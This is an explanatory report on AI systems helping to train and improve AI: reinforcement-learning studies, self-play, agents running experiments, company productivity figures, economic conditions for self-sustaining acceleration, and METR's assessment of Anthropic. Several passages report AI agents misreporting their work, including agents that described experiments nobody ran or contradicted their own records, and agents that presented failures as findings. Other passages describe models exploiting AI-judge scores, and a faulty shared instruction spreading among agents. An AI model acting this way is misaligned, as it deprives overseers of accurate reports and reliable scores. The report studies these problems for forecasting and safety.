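| Attempts per problem | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
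|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 50% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 256 | 50% | 13% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| 1,024 | 63% | 19% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems at levels 4 and 5 within 16 attempts. Its training had included only the first three levels, so it must have learned shortcuts on easier problems and applied them to harder ones.

Abdulsalam and colleagues also tried a simpler method, in which the model copies its own successful attempts. It improved faster than GRPO at first but soon levelled off, so a comparison early in the run would have favoured the method that ended up worse. A successful attempt can include a useless or invalid step, and copying preserves it, whereas GRPO discourages steps that are more common in failures than in successes. With GRPO, shortcuts became more common from about step 5,000 and outnumbered single replacements by about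 step 12,500.

The result also held for Qwen3-4B, a real language model, on the task of simplifying logic circuits. After reinforcement learning, it solved 57 of 160 problems that were too long for single steps, with at most 16 attempts at each. Before the training, it had rarely solved such problems even with 1,024 attempts. On 7 of 9 circuits, it also correctly used one shortcut that the training had never required.

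The original model solved no problems at levels 4 and 5, but it might still have had a small chance of solving them. Zero successes in 32,768 attempts across 32 problems are consistent with an average success rate of up to about one in 11,000. At such a low rate, the model lacks the ability for practical purposes. It could already do the individual steps, and reinforcement learning taught it to combine them.

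Both studies can be right, because Abdulsalam and colleagues designed problems that the model could not solve without combining steps, and the problems in the earlier study may not have required this. Yue and colleagues thought that longer training or more interaction with an environment might produce new reasoning. The later study matters more to a forecaster, because one clear counterexample is enough to show that a model's score over many attempts is not an upper limit on what training can add. The outcome also depended on an easily missed detail of pretraining. Models that had seen the right kind of replacements just as often, but less often one after another, mostly failed to develop shortcuts.

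### Models that write the problems or grade the answers

In Absolute Zero and R-Zero, two systems from 2025, a model writes problems for itself and learns by solving them, with no human examples. The problem-writer gets the highest reward for problems that the solver gets right only some of the time, because the solver learns nothing from a group of attempts that all succeed or all fail. According to the survey by Chen and colleagues, this method works remarkably well when a program can check the answers.

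Training a solver on problems from a problem-writer also tends to fail. The problem-writer may produce only a narrow range of problems that earn its reward, and the solver then runs out of new things to learn. One study in the survey concluded that this training normally collapses unless the developer both filters the problems and ties the reward to something outside the model.

For a safety team, the larger difficulty is that nobody knows beforehand what the model will practise. The forecasters in *Alignment Forecasting* predicted misbehaviour by reading the training data, but nobody can read problems that the model has yet to write.

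Models can also grade answers, which extends training to essays, advice and other work that no program can check. AI judges agree with people about 80% of the time, but they favour long answers and answers like their own. Heavy training on such a judge's scores at first improves a model's answers and then makes them worse, while the scores may keep rising.

The risk is greater when the same model writes and grades the answers. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 70% of the time and the right one 30% of the time, a majority vote among nine of its attempts will pick the wrong answer about 90% of the time. Training on the winning answers makes the model more confident in its mistake, and its records show growing agreement among its attempts. A developer who relied on those records would forecast an improvement that wasn't happening.

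A small amount of outside information can make a large difference when models revise their own work. In an experiment called Mirror Loop, models from three companies did this for ten rounds. When they had nothing to check their work against, the amount they changed fell by 55% over the experiment, and they mostly reworded what they had. A single verification step in the third round was enough to make them start making larger changes again.

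### Agents that rewrite their own code

An agent's model runs inside a program that supplies its instructions, tools and memory. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system, lets a coding agent rewrite that program while the model itself stays the same. The system keeps a branching archive of agents, chosen by their scores on two programming benchmarks, as described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The agents cannot change some parts of the search. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea of a Gödel machine, which would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are out of reach in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine uses benchmark scores instead.

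Rewriting the program narrows the elicitation gap, so a model can become more capable in use after its developer has tested it, without further training. But people can read a changed program line by line, which they can't do with a model's parameters.

The gains from this sort of self-modification are still uneven. On SkillsBench, which tests reusable instructions for agents, those written by people raised success rates by 16.2 percentage points, while those written by models made no measurable difference. Bad changes can also last, and if agents share a library of instructions, one faulty or malicious entry can spread to all of them.

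### Agents that run training experiments

In the simplest version of automated AI research, an agent proposes a change to training code, runs the training, and keeps the change if the score improves. According to *Rehearse* (2026), the agent's choices of what to try next become more committed but less reliable as it accumulates successes, a weakness the paper calls a "confidence cliff".

Google's AlphaEvolve applies a similar search to programs in general. It has found faster code for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the computation in training a model, and better ways to schedule jobs in Google's data centres. Some of its improvements therefore make the next round of AI development cheaper.

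A-Evolve-Training ran the whole post-training of a 30-billion-parameter model for several weeks without human involvement. It proposed changes to the data and methods, launched the training runs, evaluated the results and selected which changes to keep. The final model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, where the best human entry scored 0.87, and came eighth out of roughly 4,000. Partway through, the system detected that its internal score was reaching new highs while the outside score stayed flat. It then began to treat a high internal score as a bad sign, which it could do only because people had supplied an outside score for comparison.

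Companies also use models to train the products they sell. OpenAI said in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 81-page safety document doesn't mention this.

### How far Anthropic and OpenAI have gone

According to Anthropic's essay, Claude's share of the company's new code rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company cautions that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks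 the true figure was somewhat lower.

Claude also succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended programming tasks in May, up from about 26% six months earlier. However, another copy of Claude judged whether each session succeeded, which is one of the weaker signals in the ranking.

Other figures come from tests with a fixed goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times. The starting code left a lot of room for improvement, so the results are not a reason to expect a similar gain in real training runs.

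The April project on AI safety looked for a way to have a weak model supervise a stronger one without holding it back. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. The AI agents closed 97% of the gap in a combined 800 hours of work, at a computing cost of about $18,000. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, which suggests that some of the gain was specific to the test.

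Anthropic also tried to measure judgment. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude took a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked them to suggest the next step. A judge model, given the outcome of the session, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Opus 4.5 five months earlier. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. If those two rates apply generally, Mythos Preview would make the better suggestion more than half the time only if researchers were going wrong at more than two-thirds of such moments.

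OpenAI reports that by mid-August its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person in its research organisation. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of computing on agents each day. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since records began in January 2025, but OpenAI had added so much computing power by then that agents can't account for the whole increase. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. According to Fortune (2026), the automated researcher that OpenAI is aiming for would choose its own research questions, which is the part of the work that agents now do least.

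### Tests of research judgment

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments, separately from how well they write code. In each of eight AI research tasks, the tested model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second model, the same one every time, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one processor. The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

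The experts needed 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), and this ratio has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the models' final results, compared with the experts', has doubled only every 14.6 months, and its growth shows no sign of speeding up. An attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

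Over a year, the first rate gives a 16-fold improvement and the second a 1.8-fold one, although both come from the same experiments. The rates can differ this much because progress slows late in a task. If an expert spends the last 20 of 40 hours on a tiny improvement, a model that is only slightly better can reach the same score in half the time. The faster rate is right for estimating how much computing a company would save, but it would badly exaggerate how much the results are improving.

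TasteVal's tasks have a numerical score and quick feedback, and the experts were not allowed to use AI to plan their experiments. Kirgis and colleagues used tasks without a numerical score. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model access and additional computing for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed what the agents had written.

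The agents did all the engineering. They repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the ones the human authors had started with. But both of the agents' papers were clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them within ten hours and presented the failures as findings. Both projects used less than half of their model budget. One reviewer said an agent had committed a "proof by example" fallacy by drawing a general conclusion from a few failed attempts.

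AI reviewers had also criticised the agents' work while it was under way, making many of the points that the human reviewers later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. This suggests that models may be better at recognising weak research than at producing strong research, in which case a developer could use AI reviews as a reward in training. But there were only two papers, both bad, so the AI reviewers might have rejected any paper.

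The study has limits. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Two of the study's authors, Narayanan and Kapoor, expect AI research to be automated only gradually. But nearly all the same problems appeared when one experiment was repeated with GPT-5.6 Sol. Before the experiments, twelve collaborators gave a median estimate of 30% for the chance that a paper would reach at least a weak acceptance. Although they study AI agents closely, most of them misjudged which part of the work would be hard, expecting the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

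*Into the Unknown* (2026) found a more serious problem in the natural sciences. Scientists at American national laboratories gave nine agents directions for follow-up research and listed the conditions a good paper would have to meet. None of the agents' 135 papers met them all, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work that nobody had done or reported numbers that contradicted the agent's own records. Kirgis and colleagues looked for such misconduct and found no significant cases. But if agents misreport their experiments, a company that lets them do its research will have worse information about its own models.

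Anthropic responds to such results by arguing that AI research seldom depends on brilliant ideas. It says that most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude is already good at this. As Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge, neither TasteVal nor the NeurIPS study can settle the point, because nobody outside the companies knows how much of their progress comes from work with a clear score.

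### Whether a closed loop converges on sameness

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) compares a system that improves itself without outside input to a microphone next to its own loudspeaker, where the sound feeds back until only a howl is left. The agents that a company runs in parallel are copies of one model with the same training, so in Salvaggio's view the tasks they choose will converge. As an example, he cites the NeurIPS study, in which agents persisted with failing approaches when they should have looked for new ones. He also discusses the survey's claim about signals and human judgment, and adds that a signal good enough for one task may be useless for another.

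A closed loop loses variety because each generation's training sample can miss rare methods. If 1% of a model's answers use some unusual method, and its successor trains on 100 of the model's answers, chosen at random, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 uses the method. The successor then cannot learn it. Over many generations, rare methods disappear one after another. *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models* (2026) argues formally that models which learn only from their own outputs degenerate in this way, while models with a lasting source of outside information need not.

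The usual reply is that code and mathematics provide such a source. When an agent runs a program, the result can contradict what the agent expected, so the loop isn't closed in Salvaggio's sense. Salvaggio accepts that code is checkable but doubts that progress there will carry over to everything else self-improvement requires. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reports that more than two-thirds of the self-improvement systems it surveyed already check their work against a target that a machine can verify. Across 22 fields, whether anyone had built such a loop depended on whether a machine could check the work, not on how good models were at it.

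This reply refutes the claim that self-training must end in noise, but not the weaker claim that it narrows a model's range. Yue and colleagues' models had good checks and still lost some of their range. A check also can't show that a question is no longer worth asking, so an agent may keep improving a score long after the score has stopped measuring anything useful. Chen and colleagues conclude that purely closed loops degrade, that no practical system has to be closed, and that nobody yet knows how little outside information is enough to prevent the degradation.

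If the pace of self-training depends on how well results can be checked, forecasters can at least expect it to improve some abilities sooner than others. This is only partly reassuring, because hacking is one of the easiest abilities to check. A program can detect whether an attack on a test network succeeded.

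## When AI improving AI would speed up on its own

AI can help train its successors without speeding up progress, because its help may only offset the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement. Progress accelerates if the help grows faster than the difficulty. Economists have recently turned this comparison into a condition whose parts can be measured, at least in principle.

### Good's argument and its gap

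Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

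The premises show that the machine could design a better one, but not how much better or how long the work would take. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, the successor designs one that is 5% better than itself, the next improvement is 2.5%, and so on. Every machine in the series designs a better one, but none is more than about 21% better than the first.

Research often gets harder in this way. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that steady progress in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development has required more and more researchers. The paper's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. Yudkowsky recast Good's explosion as a question about "cognitive reinvestment", or how much intelligence a system gains by using its existing intelligence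 to improve itself.

### Automation, acceleration and explosion

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, distinguish three things that Good's argument treats as one. AI research is automatable when AI can, on its own, make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, at the same cost. Even then, a company might still employ people, for example because regulators require it. In a self-sustaining acceleration, AI keeps speeding up progress in capabilities without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. In an intelligence explosion, capabilities reach infinity in a finite time.

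Even fully automated research could slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than the AI researchers' abilities. Research could also start to accelerate while people still did part of the work. Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" more loosely, for any AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that the strict definition is very demanding. If each trip around the loop, from one system to the better system it helps to build, takes at least a month, at most twelve fit into a year, and each adds a finite amount of capability. Capability could then grow faster than any exponential curve without ever becoming infinite. To reach infinity in a finite time, the trips would have to keep getting shorter without limit. In an example from the 1980s, AI systems doing research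 double the speed of computers in two years. Because they then run twice as fast, the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the rounds of improvement could keep getting shorter like this. A large training run can now last three months or more, although developers can also improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch. Safety teams mainly need to know whether an acceleration would sustain itself, since even a finite one could outpace every safeguard.

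### The condition, step by step

Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a developer can reach the same capability with half the training compute. Its growth rate is Ȧ/A, where Ȧ is the yearly improvement in A. Progress accelerates on its own if this rate rises as A rises, while human labour and compute stay the same.

Economists use elasticities for this kind of problem. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Suppose A rises by 1%. This changes Ȧ in two ways:

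- Better algorithms make further ones easier or harder to find. The elasticity ε(Ȧ, A) measures this direct effect.
- Better algorithms also produce more capable models, which then help with the research. Capability rises by ε(C, A) percent, and each of those percentage points raises Ȧ by ε(Ȧ, C) percent, so the effect around the AI loop is the product of the two.

Since A itself has risen by 1%, the growth rate Ȧ/A goes up only if Ȧ rises by more than 1%. The condition is therefore

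ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

To take invented numbers, suppose the direct effect is 0.4 and a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.3%. If a 1% gain in capability raises the yearly improvement by 1.2%, the total is 0.4 + 1.2 × 0.3 = 0.76, and progress fades. If it raises the yearly improvement by 2.5%, the total is 0.4 + 2.5 × 0.3 = 1.15, and progress accelerates. If the first doubling of efficiency takes a year in both cases, later ones take this long:

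| Doubling of efficiency | Total elasticity 0.76 | Total elasticity 1.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 14 months | 11 months |
| 5th | 23 months | 8 months |
| 10th | 54 months | 5 months |
| 20th | 283 months | 1.7 months |

Even in the fading case, there is a great deal of progress, and AI contributes to all of it. In the accelerating case, infinitely many doublings would fit into about ten years if the elasticities never changed. But the twentieth doubling would have to take less time than one of today's long training runs, so the formula would probably stop applying before then.

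### What the available numbers suggest

To estimate whether the condition holds today, Cunningham and colleagues rewrote it as a product of three factors that has to exceed one. The first is the return to research, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research inputs. They set this factor to 1 because efficiency and inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The second is how much a more capable model adds to research effort. The third is how much an increase in efficiency adds to capability, which they measured with the ECI, Epoch AI's combined benchmark score.

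On that index, tripling efficiency adds about seven points. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points would have to triple research effort, an increase of about 15% per point on the logarithmic scale the paper uses.

No study has measured the actual productivity gain per point, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was little firm evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity, or about 9% per point over those 16 points. This is below the threshold, which would have required a nearly twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

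Even 9% per point is probably too high as an average. People tend to overestimate such gains, and labour is only one input to research. The calculation also mixes two models, because the staff were describing Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. Thomas Kwa, whose argument appears in METR's *Notes*, inferred from Anthropic's figures on merged code that coding agents alone had made its researchers more than twice as productive. A twofold gain would work out to about 4% per point.

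But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the recent figure would be about 17%, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, and their model doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The threshold itself is also uncertain. Published estimates of the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency run from 1.5-fold, for pretraining small models, to tenfold, for all the methods used to develop a model. With the other numbers unchanged, they give these thresholds:

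| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

At the tenfold rate, a gain of 9% per point would already be enough. But research inputs may now be growing faster too, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the paper's co-authors, call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026). The calibration is better evidence of which quantities matter than of whether the companies have passed the threshold.

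### Whether more researchers can make up for fewer experiments

Even if AI supplied millions of researchers, they would need computing power to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examined how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between staff and computing power from 2014 to 2024. As compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, the companies bought far more of it per employee. From the size of this shift, Whitfill and Wu estimated a value of 2.58 for the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces the other. A value above 1 means that extra researchers can make up for a shortage of compute, while below 1 the shortage eventually stops progress from accelerating.

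Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption to reflect that researchers may need experiments close in size to the newest models, since a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. The cost of an experiment that size had risen faster than wages. With this change, the same data gave an elasticity of about zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. An explosion would then be possible only if algorithms improved at an accelerating rate even with a fixed number of human researchers, which they find implausible.

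Smaller experiments could ease the bottleneck, but to remove it, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from them. Researchers can learn from experiments much smaller than the full-size model, as OpenAI did when it forecast GPT-4's loss. If experiments at a thousandth of full size are informative enough, a company can run a thousand times as many. But that increase happens only once, and the number of experiments then stays fixed while the number of AI researchers grows.

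The data cannot settle the question, because there are only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. They based this on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. A change in the true ratio over the decade could overturn the results, though a different but constant ratio would affect them little. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

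Companies can also use the revenue from better models to buy more compute. This could sustain an acceleration that would have stopped if compute were fixed, but the acceleration would be slower because data centres take years to build.

### Work that only people can do

AI agents are still poor at choosing what to research. If people have to keep doing it, they will limit the pace of everything else. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) calculates this limit. Suppose AI can do 90% of research tasks and has unlimited compute. People can then concentrate on the remaining 10% and do ten times as much of it. If research needs every task in a fixed proportion, total output can rise only tenfold. If more of one task can partly make up for less of another, the limit is higher, at roughly 370-fold under Tadepalli's central estimate of this flexibility.

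The limit also rises as AI takes over more of the work. Tadepalli estimated how quickly this happens from METR's time horizon and the lengths of 96 of its tasks. Each time the horizon doubles, AI becomes able to do about 60% of the work that only people could do before. In Tadepalli's central estimate, this is more than three times as fast as self-sustaining acceleration requires.

That estimate measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes. But choosing the right experiment might take an expert only an hour, and a model that can finish a week-long programming job might still choose experiments badly. Chan and colleagues say there is no good evidence on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

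AI's help can also run out when it improves only part of the training process. Suppose training a model has two parts that each take 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only the second. Halving the second part's compute cuts the total from 100 to 75, a reduction of 25%. The fourth halving cuts the total by less than 6%, and no number of halvings brings it below 50. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". The early halvings could look like the start of a lasting acceleration.

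In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples but takes only the low-hanging ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, much sooner than it does with human labour. This plateau applies to one generation of agents. A more capable successor could find improvements that are harder to find, and the feedback loop of AI improving AI would be stronger or weaker depending on how much harder they are.

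### Data, and algorithms that need scale

AI researchers might also run short of data. Chan and colleagues project that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress. People may struggle to write useful examples for systems more capable than themselves. The counterargument is that models can learn from their own attempts wherever a computer can check the results, as it can in much of AI research. This works less well in biology, where checking a result may require a slow and expensive laboratory experiment.

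A less obvious bottleneck comes from how algorithms improved in the past. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without several of the main innovations, and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Much of the rest seemed to come from changes whose benefits grow with scale. LSTMs, an older type of network, needed 7.9 times as much compute as transformers to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to 2023 levels of compute, the researchers found that the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data made up 88% of the gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

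If future algorithms also pay off only at larger scale, AI researchers with a fixed amount of compute could keep inventing better ones and gain little from them. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula

C = min(A, T) × T

where T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A any further does nothing until the company gets more compute.

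They also reply that companies may have found algorithms suited to large scale because their compute was growing and they looked for nothing else. An AI system improving itself with fixed compute would have reason to seek algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as some university laboratories do now. This is plausible, but it depends on large improvements that nobody has yet found. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, so their figures for large scale are extrapolations too.

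### Narrow and broad capabilities

The condition concerns only the capabilities that help to improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call these "narrow" and call the capabilities that matter to the wider economy "broad". Narrow capabilities could accelerate while broad ones did not. This could happen, for instance, if optimising code needed only a fast automatic check but running a business or developing a drug needed scarce data from the real world.

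Algorithmic efficiency could improve at an increasing rate while growth in broad capability slows. In the example with a total elasticity of 1.15, the first three doublings of efficiency take 12, 10.8 and 9.7 months. If they raise broad capability by 10%, 8% and 6.4%, its growth falls from about 0.83% a month during the first doubling to 0.74% during the second and 0.66% during the third. Forecasting broad capability therefore also requires knowing whether each gain in efficiency adds less to it than the one before.

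Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term. It would probably extend to other work that is easy to check, including mathematics and hacking, so it could still be harmful. It might also broaden abruptly if a system optimising benchmarks discovered a way to learn from very little data, which would help with nearly everything.

### A reproduction number for improvements

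Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a closely related condition by treating improvements a little like infections. An epidemic grows if each case causes more than one new case. Burtsev's "recursive reproduction number" measures whether a gain in AI's research ability leads to a larger or smaller gain in the next round:

R = χa/σ

Here, a is how much a gain in research ability could raise the productivity of later research. χ is the share of this benefit that gets through testing and training into the next system, and σ is how quickly research becomes harder. Gains grow from round to round if R is above 1 and shrink if R is below 1.

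The condition from Cunningham and colleagues can also be written as a ratio, with the effect around the AI loop divided by one minus the direct effect. This ratio is 0.36/0.6 = 0.6 in the fading example and 0.75/0.6 = 1.25 in the accelerating one. In both versions of the condition, the numerator reflects the strength of AI's contribution and the denominator reflects the growing difficulty of research.

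Burtsev's version shows more clearly how the company around the model affects R. If a is 3, σ is 2 and half of the potential benefit reaches the next system, R is 0.75. If the company then improves its testing and review so that 80% of the benefit reaches the next system, R rises to 1.2, even though the model is no more capable. A company could therefore cross the threshold without a new release or any change in benchmark scores.

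In Burtsev's basic model, hiring more researchers or buying more compute speeds up progress without changing R, so the pace of progress alone doesn't show whether improvement has become self-sustaining. When R is just above the threshold, the extra growth is at first too small to distinguish from an ordinary good year. R and the length of each round also limit how fast gains can grow. If R is 1.25 and each round takes six months, a gain needs about a year and a half to double, however much research the company does within each round.

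Feedback below the threshold can still speed up progress considerably. In one simulation with illustrative parameters, R stayed below 1 throughout, but the feedback cut the time to an arbitrary marker for superintelligence from 96 years to 74. Feedback above the threshold may not last, because R falls as researchers exhaust a particular approach. A new approach could then push R above 1 again.

Companies can also cross the threshold together when none has crossed it alone. Suppose each of two companies has an R of 0.7 from its own work and gains another 0.4 from the other's published methods, tools and former staff, for a total of 1.1. An inspector who examined only one company's internal work would conclude that its feedback was too weak to sustain itself.

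### Forecasting close to the threshold

A small error in estimating one elasticity can change a forecast from slowing progress to accelerating progress. Suppose the total elasticity is either 0.95 or 1.05, and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. The first five doublings would take 64 months at 0.95 and 56 months at 1.05, a difference that could easily be missed in noisy data. The twentieth doubling alone would take 23 months at 0.95 and six months at 1.05.

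Another weakness of past trends is that they come from years when companies were rapidly adding researchers and compute. Whether AI progress would speed up on its own depends on what would happen if those inputs stopped growing, which they have not yet done. A steady trend could therefore come from weak feedback and fast-growing inputs, or from stronger feedback that would keep progress going even if inputs stopped growing.

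Estimates for the period after full automation are just as sensitive. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for the return to research effort, and a return above 1 means that progress accelerates. If the return stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. But other published estimates go as low as 0.83, for computer chess, and most of their ranges include 1.

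According to Tadepalli's model, the most helpful measurements would be how quickly AI takes over new research tasks and how quickly it becomes more efficient at tasks it can already do. A self-sustaining acceleration requires both to happen quickly. Without the gain in efficiency, a company would only spread the same compute over more tasks. The central estimate for the return on efficiency is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, and a return about 6% lower than the central estimate would prevent the acceleration.

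Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence, and progress accelerated in 49% of the runs. It accelerated in none of the fifth of runs with the slowest growth in efficiency, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not the probability of an acceleration, partly because the data are so poor. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need.

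In this model, knowing the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. METR's time horizon is one of the trends that forecasters follow most closely, but knowing its exact growth rate would remove almost none of the uncertainty. The companies could supply much of the missing evidence. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what share of research spending goes to running AI models to do research, one of the figures they need to estimate the strength of the loop.

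## Measured acceleration at one AI company

Until late 2026, outsiders could judge whether AI was speeding up AI research only by the few figures that companies chose to publish. METR got a much closer look at Anthropic and published its assessment on 5 November. It concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and that AI probably caused most of the current acceleration. Readers can check only part of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed much of the evidence.

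### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees. It also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, figures on training compute and headcount, and the company's forecasts for a future model. Anthropic did not pay METR, but it let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

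*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself. METR controlled the methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline requests for data and remove any non-public information from the published text.

Anthropic used that right to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was protecting "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The removed material includes estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms were improving and details of possible bottlenecks. METR added that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its staff nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it. Publishing it in full would have let outsiders join the debate, but might not have settled it.

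METR also disclosed some problems with the process. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future by criticising the redactions.

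### How much faster

The published estimate comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR dated unreleased models by when most Anthropic employees got access to them, to put them on the same timeline as public ones. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

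That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate also depends on choices in the analysis, such as the assumed distribution of task difficulty. METR's alternatives gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa notes that most fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the result was 1.4.

| Analysis | Pace relative to the earlier trend | Months of earlier progress made in a year |
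|---|---|---|
| Lowest alternative | 1.1 | 13 |
| All developers' models | 1.4 | 17 |
| Main analysis | 1.9 | 23 |
| Highest alternative | 2.9 | 35 |

At the bottom of this range, there is hardly any acceleration. METR suggested two reasons why the figure was lower for all developers than for Anthropic alone. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make the recent rise look too steep, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

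METR's overall judgment also drew on the evidence that Anthropic removed. Most of METR's team thought that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Readers who have seen only the published chart have reason to be less confident than METR that the figure is close to 2.

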